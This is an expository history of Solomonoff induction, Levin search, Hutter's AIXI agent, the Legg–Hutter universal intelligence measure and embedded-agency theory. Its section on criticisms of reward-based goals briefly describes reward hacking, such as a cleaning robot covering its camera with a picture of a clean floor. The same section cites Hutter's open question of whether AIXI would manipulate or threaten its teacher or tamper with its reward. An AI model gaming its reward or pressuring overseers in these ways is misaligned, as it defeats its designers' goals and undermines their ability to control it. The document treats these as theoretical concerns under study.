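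Gambling illustrates dominance. Two people bet on each bit of a sequence at even odds, dividing their money between 0 and 1 according to their probabilities. One knows the sequence and doubles her money every time. The other uses M. If the program for the sequence is 100 bits long, dominance guarantees that the second gambler never falls more than 100 doublings behind. That is a large handicap, but the limit is fixed, so after 1,000 bits he has still gained the equivalent of at least 900 doublings. Solomonoff credits the information theorist Tom Cover with showing that betting by M gives an extremely large yield.

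The convergence theorem turns this fixed handicap into a limit on errors. First rearrange the inequality and take logarithms:

ln [μ(x) / M(x)] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the left-hand side is a sum with one term for each symbol. If p is the true probability that the next bit is a 1 and q is the probability that M gives it, the expected size of that term is

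p ln (p/q) + (1 − p) ln [(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

This quantity is zero when q equals p, and it is always at least 2(p − q)². Replacing each term by this smaller one and dividing by two gives Solomonoff's theorem:

Expected total of (p − q)² ≤ K(μ) ln 2 / 2

For a process with a 100-bit program, the limit on total expected squared error is about 34.7 over the entire sequence, however long it is. If M's probability is off by 0.5, the squared error is 0.25, so errors that large can happen at most 138 times on average. Errors of 0.1 can happen about 3,470 times. With a million-bit program, the limit rises to about 347,000, which is still finite.

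Conventional statistical methods do worse by this standard. Solomonoff notes that their total squared error keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. This is because a statistician estimating a coin's bias usually allows for any number between 0 and 1, and most of those numbers need infinitely many digits to specify. If the bias is exactly 1/3, M can eventually settle on 1/3, because a short program describes it.

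The derivation above uses Solomonoff's version of the rule, in which the two probabilities always add up to one. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), Solomonoff reported that Gács had also proved the theorem for Levin's semimeasure, but with a larger limit. This gave Solomonoff a practical argument for rescaling the probabilities, which he and Levin had long disagreed about. The semimeasure's probabilities can add up to less than one, but this shortfall is also limited. According to another 2008 paper, summarised in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, the probabilities that a randomly chosen program stops producing output have an expected total of at most K(μ) ln 2, or about 69 for a 100-bit process.

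### Errors can come late

The theorem limits the total error to a finite amount but not when errors occur, so a large error could still follow a million nearly perfect predictions. Solomonoff inferred that the error on individual bits must shrink faster than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of bits so far. That follows if the error shrinks steadily, which the theorem does not guarantee.

If a sequence has about a million 0s followed by 1s forever, M assigns a rising probability to another 0 for most of the first million bits, and its prediction is badly wrong when the first 1 arrives. The theorem allows for this because a program for the sequence has to specify where the change happens. That typically takes about 20 bits, which raises K(μ) and therefore the permitted error.

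Solomonoff discusses a more realistic case, in which we ask a system questions about algebra until it makes few errors and then suddenly switch to linguistics. We would expect the errors to grow. He explains that a process that can answer both kinds of question has a much longer description than one that can answer only the algebra questions, so K(μ) goes up. But if we had always planned to switch subjects, K(μ) was high from the beginning and we didn't know it. In practice nobody knows K(μ), so nobody can work out how much of the permitted error is still to come. A long run of good predictions is evidence for a simple process, but the theorem does not guarantee that the next prediction will be good.

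The theorem also assumes that a computable process generates the data. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, was not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". Dominance gives a weaker result without this assumption. A predictor's loss on each bit is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that appeared. On any sequence, M's total loss is at most K(μ) bits more than that of any computable predictor μ. If a 100-bit program predicts the stock market well, M's total loss will be at most 100 bits more than that program's, even if the market follows no computable law.

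Sterkenburg compares this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that no method is sure to work, and tried to show that induction would succeed if any method could. M nearly meets that standard. But Sterkenburg objects that M is compared with computable methods and isn't computable itself, so its success doesn't show that anyone can have a method this good.

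The theorem partly settles the question of the reference machine that Solomonoff left open in 1964. If a computable process generates the data, predictions based on two different machines both converge to the true probabilities, and so to each other. A 1,000-bit translator between the machines can raise the bound on squared error by at most about 347. Without the assumption of a computable process, the predictions may not converge. Sterkenburg cites a proof that for any two versions of M, there are sequences on which their predictions never do.

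### Predicting only some of the bits

Often only part of a sequence needs to be predicted. A program that sorts black-and-white films from colour ones reads each film and then labels it, so it needs to predict only the labels. But the 1978 theorem's limit on prediction error depends on the complexity of the whole sequence, including the films. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) uses this example to show why that limit isn't much help. The rule for labelling films may be short, but a realistic probability distribution over films could be extremely complicated.

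Their simplest case is a sequence such as 001100001100…, in which each bit in an even position copies the bit before it. The bits in odd positions can form any sequence, including one that no program could generate. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had reported that M's error on the copied bits goes to zero, but their argument relied on a proof that Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find in print.

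Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that the total error on the copied bits can still be infinite, where the error is the probability that M gives to the wrong bit. Errors of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, for example, shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The sum of the squared errors is always finite, but the upper bound they could prove is huge. It grows at least as fast as 2^(2k) for a pattern with a *k*-bit program, so for a 100-bit program it exceeds 10⁶⁰. They don't know whether a much smaller bound would hold. For labelling tasks like the film example, they found a far smaller bound, which grows roughly as *k*³ if the labelling program runs within a fixed time limit.

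They illustrate the infinite total with two people predicting sunrises. The first sees only the record of past sunrises and some random information. The second also has a box that produces extra information every day, with no known connection to the sun. Both become ever more confident that the sun will rise tomorrow, but the second may also become convinced that it will someday fail to rise. If she puts the chance of failure at 1/2 on the first day, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on, her probability that the sun rises on every one of the first *N* days is 1/(*N* + 1), which goes to zero as *N* grows.

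This is strange behavior for an ideal reasoner, but it requires a very unusual box. Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out that no program can produce the information that causes this behavior, and that a computable random process produces it with probability zero. So the example doesn't contradict the 1978 theorem. When we know in advance which bits need predicting, a variant of M that treats the other bits as given keeps the total error finite.

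### Incomputability as the price of completeness

Solomonoff thought that people worried too much about incomputability. Grace Solomonoff quotes his slogan: "Incomputability — it's not a bug, it's a feature!" He called a method complete if it will find any regularity in the data that a program can describe, using a relatively small sample. In *Algorithmic Probability*, Solomonoff (2009) argues that a complete method has to be incomputable. His version of the diagonal argument builds a sequence that starts with a 0 and continues, at each step, with the bit that a given computable method considers less likely.

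He contrasted M with minimum description length, a method developed by the statistician Jorma Rissanen. It starts with a chosen class of computable models and selects the model that gives the shortest description of the data. This avoids incomputability, but the method will never find a pattern outside the chosen class, whereas a search through all programs might.

Solomonoff argued that in practice we never need the exact value of M. We can test as many models as time allows and combine the best ones. We won't know how close the result is to M, but he thought we rarely need to. It is enough to estimate how well our current models will predict new data, for example by testing them on data we held back.

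The first half of this argument is sound, since it repeats Putnam's proof and draws a different conclusion from it. But the argument shows that completeness requires incomputability, not that incomputability is an advantage in itself, because many incomputable procedures learn nothing.

The second half is less convincing. Solomonoff wrote that if we spend enough time searching, we will eventually get as little error as possible. That is true of a single prediction if we can wait indefinitely. But any working system has to predict by some deadline, which makes it a computable method and therefore incomplete by his own argument. If it runs every short program for as long as the deadline allows, it can learn patterns that are quick to compute but misses those that take too long. Testing on held-out data doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it measures performance on data like what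 we already have. If the sequence is a million 0s followed by 1s, a model that always predicts 0 would pass any such test on the first million bits.

So Solomonoff was right that a computable method has to give something up, and that a method that searches more widely gives up less. But M's guarantee doesn't apply to approximations of M.

### Levin search

Any search through programs must avoid getting stuck on one that never stops. In 1973 Levin described a way to do this for problems where we know the output we want from a machine and need to find an input that produces it. McCarthy had described mathematical problems in the same way at Dartmouth. Solving *x* + sin *x* = 3 means finding a number for which the calculation gives 3, and proving a theorem means finding a string of symbols that a proof checker will accept.

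Levin search divides computing time between the candidates according to their probabilities. In the version Solomonoff used, we set a total time *T* and run each candidate for time *pT*, where *p* is its probability. If no candidate works, we double *T* and start again. A candidate that would run forever uses only its share of the time.

Solomonoff justified this by analogy with a gambling house where every bet has the same prize but the bets differ in price and in the chance of winning. A gambler who wants to spend as little as possible before winning should always take the bet with the highest chance of winning per dollar. Levin search applies the same rule with time in place of money.

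Solomonoff's limit of 2*t*/*p* on the search time, where *t* is the time needed to test the right candidate, depends on where the doubling starts. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-thousand candidate that needs one second, if *T* starts at one second, the candidate's share first reaches a full second when *T* is 1,024 seconds. All the rounds together then take at most 2,047 seconds, which is close to his limit. If *T* starts at 1.9 seconds instead, the search succeeds when *T* is about 1,946 seconds and could take over an hour in total, nearly twice as long. A safe general limit is therefore 4*t*/*p*.

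The search is slow when *p* is tiny. If the candidates are programs and each additional bit halves their probability, it also doubles the search time. At 2*t*/*p*, the search for a program that takes one millionth of a second to test lasts about two seconds if the program has 20 bits, 25 days if it has 40 and 73,000 years if it has 60. Levin proved that his search is optimal up to a constant factor, meaning that for any given method of solving these problems, the search takes at most a fixed multiple of that method's time. The multiple depends on the length of the method's program, so it can be large enough to allow a search of 73,000 years. In a 2002 abstract, Solomonoff described the simple version as practical only for very small problems.

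### Solomonoff's proposal for AI

Solomonoff planned to make the right candidates more probable by learning from earlier problems. He presented this plan in 1985 at the first workshop on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The organisers set up the workshop to protest a conference panel that had dismissed probability as misguided or inadequate for AI. Grace Solomonoff recalls that he called it a guerrilla workshop.

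The paper, published in 1986, uses learning arithmetic notation as an example. The machine receives "35, 41, +" followed by 76 and has to find the connection. It can write short programs using seven symbols, three for the items in the problem and four for the basic operations. The correct program takes the first item, takes the second and adds them. If all seven symbols are equally likely, this three-symbol program has a probability of 1/7 × 1/7 × 1/7, or 1/343. Writing the answer directly as a 16-bit number has a probability of 1/65,536, so the program is already a much better explanation.

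After many examples, the machine detects that nearly all the programs that work begin with the first item and then the second. That leaves only the operation to guess, and the probability of the right program rises to about 1/7. The machine then detects that a plus sign in the problem goes with addition in the program, and the probability rises to nearly one. The search time falls by a factor of several hundred.

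The full system would repeat this process with harder problems. It would use Levin search to solve a problem and then spend about as long looking for a shorter description of everything it had learned, including the new solution. Shorter descriptions mean higher probabilities, which would speed up the next search. Solomonoff compared this to the way Kepler's laws summarised Tycho Brahe's planetary observations and made Newton's laws easier to find.

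He admitted in the paper that he had programmed very little of the system. The only program written specifically for it compressed text by giving short names to frequent sequences of symbols. The plan also depended on a person choosing problems in the right order, so that solving each one put the next within reach. In 2002 he called this sequence perhaps the most critical component. He thought that designing the sequence could become "as difficult as teaching people" for some versions of the search.

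### Neural networks as approximations

Later researchers tried to approximate Solomonoff's rule by training neural networks instead of searching through programs. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues ran random programs for a limited time and trained a network to predict their output, using no real-world data. The idea is that random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so a network that predicts their output well has to behave somewhat like M. The network learns "in context", meaning it adjusts its predictions as it processes each new sequence, without changing its internal settings.

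Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend a version of Solomonoff induction that takes account of the information a learner already has, see signs that modern AI systems roughly approximate the ideal. Some of the evidence concerns networks before any training. Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) set a network's parameters at random and found that it computed simple functions far more often than complicated ones, as measured by a standard compression algorithm. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) proved that an unexpectedly large share of a wide network's possible settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. If you pick settings at random until the network fits the data, you will therefore probably get one that behaves like a smaller network. This may help explain why large networks often do well on new data even when they have enough parameters to memorise the training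 data.

A narrow network differs from a short program, however. Small networks can imitate small electronic circuits, but a short program can also loop for millions of steps. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that language models get closer to general computation when they write out intermediate steps. They leave open whether networks favour all short programs, and what the results for random settings imply about the training methods people actually use.

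They also warn against attributing a network's success to its training data alone. Even data drawn from M itself would not determine what a network does on inputs it hasn't seen. If a network trained on random programs does well on unfamiliar sequences, its design or the way it learns must be part of the reason. They suggest studying what biases successful systems have before seeing any data.

Sterkenburg has a more basic objection. He argues that for any computable prediction method, we can choose a universal machine and a time limit that make the method count as an approximation to M. Calling a neural network an approximation to Solomonoff induction is therefore almost uninformative on its own. He finds Mingard and colleagues' results interesting as evidence of one particular simplicity bias, but doubts that linking them to a universal prior helps explain why networks work. His objection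 has less force against Grau-Moya and colleagues, because they chose how to generate their programs before they trained the network, so we can check how closely the network matches the ideal predictor for those programs.

A trained network is also a computable predictor, so Putnam's construction gives a sequence that it can never learn. That sequence is unlikely to come up by chance, because the obvious program for it has to include all the network's parameters, which may number in the billions. If no much shorter program exists, the convergence theorem would allow M itself billions of errors before it learned the sequence. Patterns with short programs that take a long time to run are a more serious gap between the network and M, because M learns them after few errors. Grau-Moya and colleagues' time limit kept such patterns out of the training data.

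## 2000–2007: From prediction to a definition of intelligent action

A computer that could run M would assign very accurate probabilities to the next symbol of any computable sequence, but it would do nothing else. Given a weak chess player's past games, it would predict the weak moves that player was likely to make next. It would not look for better moves, because Solomonoff's rule includes no measure of winning.

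In 2000, Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined Solomonoff's prior with decision theory, which works out the best action for someone who knows how likely each consequence is. Hutter distinguished passive problems, such as weather forecasting, where the forecast doesn't change the weather, from active ones, such as chess, where each move changes the positions the player will face later. Solomonoff's rule is enough for passive problems. In an active problem, the agent partly controls what data it will see, and it needs a way to prefer one future to another.

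### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter called his ideal agent AIXI, after the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the universal prior. In each cycle, the agent sends the environment an action, such as moving a limb, and the environment sends back an observation, such as a camera image, and a number called the reward. Rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might get +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and 0 after every other move. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over a lifetime of *m* cycles.

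Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. The guess is the action, the coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads four times in five, two heads is the better guess because it is right 64 per cent of the time. A player who knows the bias can therefore calculate the best action, and Hutter says there is nothing new in that case. But an agent usually doesn't know what environment it is in.

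Hutter's answer is to treat every program as a possible environment. An environment program *q* takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards as output. Its weight is 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, as in Solomonoff's theory. AIXI discards any program that would have responded to its past actions differently from the real environment. In cycle *k* it then picks the action

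a_k = argmax(a_k) Σ(o_k, r_k) … max(a_m) Σ(o_m, r_m) [r_k + … + r_m] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each max and Σ show whether it ranges over actions *a*, observations *o* with rewards *r*, or programs *q*. The last sum adds the weights of all the programs that would produce a particular history of observations and rewards from a particular series of actions. The square bracket contains the total reward still to come in that history. The sums before the square bracket average over what the environment might do, and each max picks the agent's best action. These sums and maxes alternate because the agent sees each observation before choosing its next action.

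Suppose AIXI has two buttons, and only two programs fit its history. Both predict that the left button pays 40 cents. A 5-bit program predicts that the right button pays nothing, and a 6-bit program predicts that it pays a dollar. The shorter program has twice the weight, so AIXI gives the programs probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If only one cycle remains, the right button is worth about 33 cents on average, so AIXI presses the left one.

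If two cycles remain, pressing left twice earns 80 cents. Pressing right first reveals which program is correct. If the right button pays nothing, the agent switches to the left button and ends with 40 cents, and if it pays a dollar, the agent presses it again and ends with two dollars. The average is 93 cents, so AIXI presses the right button. It experiments because it has time to use what it learns, without having been programmed to be curious. It is less clear whether AIXI would always experiment enough. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, left open whether it would need an extra reward for curiosity.

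The example also shows that AIXI's behaviour depends on how far ahead it plans. An agent that maximised only its next reward would play chess very badly, even if it got small rewards for capturing pieces. Hutter could set the horizon at the end of the agent's life or a fixed number of cycles ahead, and he regarded this as the only important choice in the theory, apart from minor details.

Hutter proved weaker results about AIXI than Solomonoff had proved about prediction. He showed that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. He also showed that a variant of AIXI eventually earns as much reward as an agent that knew the environment from the start, in environments where some general agent can do this. Hutter wanted stronger results, but some of the standards he considered are too demanding for any agent to meet.

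The reason is that actions can be irreversible. A predictor that gets one symbol wrong can still get the next one right. But an agent may have to choose between two identical doors, one of which locks it in an empty room forever. If it picks that door, it loses all its future reward, and no amount of intelligence could have helped it choose better.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

AIXI is an ideal agent, and a definition of intelligence also has to apply to ordinary ones. Legg and Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned each part of the sentence into mathematics. The score of an agent π is

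Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. Each extra bit in the shortest program for μ halves its weight in the sum.

The limit on total reward solves the problem of how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent gets 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 cycles the second leads by 936 to 900. The usual way to compare them is to reduce future rewards by a fixed percentage per cycle. With a 5 per cent reduction, however, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and some tasks need longer plans. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without such an adjustable setting, so they let each environment determine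 how much reward it gives early and late.

Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations, just as IQ tests accept only the simplest continuation of a series as correct. An intelligent choice can still turn out badly. In one of their examples, a man repeatedly offers you a $10 note and hands it over each time you say yes. By the thirteenth offer, yes is clearly the sensible answer, but this time he shoots anyone who says it. A less intelligent person who had missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want the measure to reward good reasoning on average, and they accept that such reasoning will sometimes fail. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats their definition as a serious attempt but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting environments this way.

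The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. A very complex environment is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. A difficult environment, in their sense, is one where every good strategy is complex.

The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and misses trivial patterns everywhere else. A basic learning program scores higher by keeping a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. It can't learn to alternate between "up" and "down", however, because it doesn't take its own last action into account. A version that remembers two cycles can, so it scores higher. Another environment is a playground slide, where resting at the bottom brings a small reward and climbing brings none until the agent slides down and collects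 a much larger one. An agent that also looks two cycles ahead will climb, so it scores higher still.

These rankings depend on the weights. Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game whose shortest program has 3 bits and a toy version of chess whose shortest program has 6. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. A generalist can expect a reward of 0.8 in the guessing game and 0.5 in chess, while a chess specialist can expect 0.2 and 0.9. On a different reference machine that has most of the rules of chess built in, chess needs only 2 bits and its weight rises to 1/4.

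| Agent | Reward in guessing game | Reward in chess | Score if chess has 6 bits | Score if chess has 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.108 | 0.225 |
| Specialist | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.039 | 0.250 |

The generalist scores much higher than the other agent on the first machine and slightly lower on the second, although neither agent has changed. Critics later showed that the choice of reference machine can greatly affect AIXI as well as the scores.

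AIXI gets the highest possible score, but this is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. The case for the measure has to rest on the informal definition behind it and on whether it ranks other agents plausibly.

### Rewards, computing costs and an incalculable score

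One criticism of the measure is that it reduces every goal to a number from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter used rewards because they needed a way to tell any agent what to do. Building a goal into the agent would limit it to that goal, and explaining the goal in words would exclude dogs, cats and most machines. Animal trainers solve the same problem with treats. The agent always tries to get more reward, but the environment can give it for winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else.

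The weakness of this reply is that an agent can get the reward without achieving the goal. A cleaning robot rewarded when a camera shows a clean floor might do best by covering the camera with a picture of one. Hutter's list of open questions about AIXI includes whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. He thought AIXI probably wouldn't tamper with its own reward system, the equivalent of taking drugs, because an early death would make it miss too much later reward. But this argument doesn't apply to tampering that is safe.

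Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the physical universe doesn't provide rewards. They say a more accurate model would include a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent accordingly, as pain and pleasure do in people. For simplicity, they made this system part of the environment. They also concede that the framework would become meaningless if the agent had complete control over its rewards.

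AIXI therefore answers the objection that a predictor can't choose between actions, but it doesn't explain where goals come from. This may be acceptable in a definition of intelligence, since people can pursue foolish goals intelligently, but it is a bigger gap in a theory of why animals behave as they do. Hutter says that the goal of animals is to survive and spread and that AI should aim to be useful to humans, but neither goal follows from his equations.

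A second criticism is that the score ignores how much computation an agent uses. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. Many people would say that this machine isn't intelligent, but with a big enough table it could get a high score. Legg and Hutter reply that an agent's inner workings don't matter if it succeeds in enough environments. They treat efficiency as a separate quantity, intelligence per unit of computation. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a study of energy efficiency, takes a similar approach. It replaces the infinite sum in Legg and Hutter's measure with a weighted list of tasks and treats the resulting score as depending on both the algorithm and the hardware.

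This separation works less well when time matters. In Legg and Hutter's framework the environment waits for each action, so a driver who needs a year to decide when to brake gets the same score as one who reacts at once. We could divide the drive into very short cycles and count a late decision as doing nothing. But we would then have to specify how much computation fits into a cycle, because the definition doesn't include such a limit.

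Hutter designed a version of AIXI with limits on computation. Given a maximum program length *l* and a maximum time *t* per cycle, it considers every program within those limits as a way of choosing actions, and it uses formal proofs to avoid relying on programs that overestimate their own performance. There are about 2^*l* such programs, so each cycle takes about *t* × 2^*l* time. With programs of up to 100 bits, that is more than 10³⁰ programs per cycle. He later described this version as still intractable.

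The third criticism is that nobody can calculate the score, because K appears in its formula. Legg and Hutter never meant the score as a practical test, but they proposed estimating it by trying agents in a large sample of environments.

### Estimating the score

Legg and Veness (2011) carried out this plan in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Short programs are more likely to come up than long ones, so a plain average of an agent's rewards already gives more weight to simple environments, and they did not have to calculate K.

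The halting problem was still an obstacle, because some programs never finish responding to an action. Legg and Veness discarded the programs that needed more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, about one in ten. They also ran each program twice, the second time with the sign of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

The most sophisticated agent tested was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. It predicts from a limited amount of recent history instead of considering all programs, and plans by sampling possible futures instead of examining them all. Hutter reports that this agent learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

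When each test lasted 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in the order that Legg and Veness expected. From worst to best, they were a random agent, an agent that ignores its observations, three programs that learn the value of each action in each situation, and MC-AIXI. In shorter tests MC-AIXI ranked lower because it learned slowly, while the others kept their order. Small changes to the reference machine made little difference. These results show that a version of the measure can work in practice, but the agents were all fairly simple and Legg and Veness tried only one basic type of reference machine. They also examined some of the environments and could not understand many of those with about 30 symbols.

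A related experiment from 2011 suggests a harder problem for the definition. Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people and a simple learning program in small artificial worlds with three, six or nine states, and the people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that the worlds' random patterns suited algorithms better than humans. They add that the test differs greatly from the universal measure because it doesn't draw its worlds from a universal machine.

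Legg and Hutter suggested in 2007 that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. If a full test confirmed this, we could conclude that people are less generally intelligent than they think, or that an average over abstract programs doesn't measure what most people mean by intelligence. Carnap's requirement that an exact concept should resemble the everyday one favours the second conclusion.

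By contrast, a recent test builds human knowledge into the reference machine. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, updated his C-Test of letter sequences by using a large language model to run the programs. A program is now a phrase in ordinary language, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", which generates the sequence Italy, Slovenia, Croatia and so on. Its length in bits is greater when the model assigns the phrase a lower probability given the start of the sequence. Adding the logarithm of the number of steps needed to run the program makes slow programs count as more complex. The lowest total found for a question estimates its difficulty before anyone has tried to solve it.

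Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models. Their success rates fell as the estimated difficulty rose (a correlation of −0.79), and their overall results correlated at 0.76 with an existing index of AI capability. A fairly small model was enough to generate and check questions that much stronger models couldn't answer. But the test covers only sequences, so it estimates something closer to prediction in Solomonoff's sense than to the ability to achieve goals in Legg and Hutter's definition. Legg and Veness had criticised the original C-Test for the same limitation, because an agent that can't act never has to decide whether to explore.

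### An agent outside its own world

All these tests, like AIXI's equation, keep the agent separate from its environment. The environment program takes the agent's actions as input, outputs observations and rewards, and describes everything except the agent. A real agent is part of its environment. A robot's processor, for example, sits in the same room as the objects it moves, and it can overheat, lose power or have an identical copy in the next room.

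Nate Soares raised this objection to Solomonoff's and Hutter's theories in 2015, arguing that a real agent has to reason about a larger world that contains it. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant developed the point in 2019 under the name "embedded agency".

The separation matters most when several agents meet. AIXI considers only environments that a program can simulate, and no program can simulate AIXI. If two AIXIs play a game against each other, neither has the correct description of its opponent among the environments it considers. The guarantee that AIXI's predictions will become accurate requires the true environment to be among them, so it doesn't apply here. Game theorists call this requirement a "grain of truth".

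Computable agents have a similar problem. An agent that considers every opponent that runs within a certain time usually needs more time than that itself, so it isn't one of the opponents it considers.

AIXI also can't treat its own actions as evidence. It knows what it has done, but its actions are inputs to the environment program, so they can't make one program more likely than another until the environment responds. This is reasonable for an agent pressing buttons on a machine, but less so for one about to play against an exact copy of itself, because its own choice then indicates what its opponent will do.

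Finally, AIXI's equation assumes that AIXI will keep choosing the best available action until its last cycle, whatever happens to the hardware. AIXI could consider a program in which all rewards stop after a hammer hits the robot running it, but it couldn't learn this from experience because the first blow would stop it from running. In 2012, Hutter asked whether AIXI would have a model of itself that included parts of its own algorithm, but left the question open.

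### Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) proposes a version of AIXI that is part of the world it models. The agent considers possible universes instead of possible environments. A universe program takes no actions as input and predicts both the agent's actions and its observations, so the agent has to learn about itself the same way it learns about everything else. If a universe program predicts that the agent will press the left button and the agent presses the right one, the agent gives that program less credence.

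For each possible action, the agent works out what it would expect to happen if it learned that it had taken that action. It then chooses the action with the best expected outcome. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. The more orthodox causal decision theory considers only what an action would cause and ignores what it indicates about things the agent can't influence.

The two theories recommend different choices in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two identical agents must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Causal reasoning favours defection because it earns more whatever the twin does. Evidential reasoning favours cooperation because an identical twin will make the same choice, and 3 is better than 1. Even if the twins aren't perfect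 copies, an evidential agent with these payoffs cooperates if it thinks the other is more than 5/7 (about 71 per cent) likely to make the same choice.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favouring short programs naturally leads to this kind of reasoning. If an agent's program has 1,000 bits, a universe containing two copies of it needs little more than 1,000 bits, because the universe's program can use the same code twice. A universe with two unrelated agents of that size needs about 2,000 bits, so any single universe of that kind gets far less weight. They prove that under a universal prior, an agent's behaviour always carries some information about its environment, including the other agents in it.

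The grain of truth problem remains. If two agents predict each other, and each prediction depends on the other, an ordinary computation can loop forever. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Benja Fallenstein and colleagues described in 2015. A program can query the oracle to learn whether any program, including one that also uses the oracle, will output a 1 with a probability above some threshold.

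The oracle avoids contradiction by sometimes answering at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. This equals the threshold in the query, the only case in which the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

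Such an oracle lets an agent consider universes that contain other agents as powerful as itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their universal agents have the grain of truth and can predict one another consistently, through any number of levels of "I think that you think". They also prove that agents with this property eventually settle into a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs.

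This result doesn't guarantee cooperation. An agent learns from what happens, so it may keep a false belief about an action it never tries. Two similar agents that both expect cooperation to fail could keep defecting without discovering their mistake. Meulemans and colleagues define a stronger equilibrium in which agents respond to their true similarities, but they prove convergence only to the subjective equilibrium.

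Like AIXI, these agents pursue rewards whose source the theory doesn't explain, and they favour universes with short programs. No computer can supply a reflective oracle, so nobody can build these agents exactly. Causal decision theorists will object that cooperating with a twin is a mistake, since one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. The agent now predicts its own actions, but it still works from a record divided into actions and observations, which a damaged or partly rewired machine might not have.

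Meulemans and colleagues see their agents as a theoretical model for AI systems built on language models, which can also use a single model to predict both their own actions and what they will observe. Copies of the same system may well interact, and each could then use its own likely behaviour to predict what the others will do. The proofs don't extend to these systems, which have no oracle and consider far fewer possible universes.

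## 2011–2026: The dispute over what makes a program short

Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI and the newer embedded agents all give more weight to shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The invariance theorem limits the effect of changing languages to a constant number of bits, but a difference of six bits can be enough to reverse a prediction about a short sequence.

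On the original machine, programs of 5 and 10 bits continued the earlier sequence 010101 with a 0 and a 9-bit program continued it with a 1, so the probability of a 0 was about 0.94. On a different machine, the program that predicts a 1 might have 3 bits and the two that predict a 0 might have 8 and 10. In units of 1/1,024, the 1 would then have a weight of 128 and the 0 a weight of 4 + 1 = 5. The probability of a 0 would fall to 5/133, or about 0.04, although no program changed length by more than 6 bits.

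If the next symbol turns out to be a 0, the 3-bit program is ruled out and the two machines agree much more closely. But on other machines, a very short program prints 01 a million times before changing the pattern. More data reduces the disagreement only if we pick the machines before seeing the data. If we pick them afterwards, Sterkenburg points out, their probabilities for that data can differ by any factor. Simon McGregor similarly pointed out in 2014 that however much data we have, infinitely many machines will support any best guess we like about a finite question.

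### Choosing a machine means choosing a prior

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, worked out which priors the choice of machine allows. They compared Solomonoff's coin-toss construction with Levin's weighted average of semimeasures. Mathematicians already knew that the resulting priors agree up to a constant factor, and Wood and colleagues proved that the two constructions produce exactly the same set of priors.

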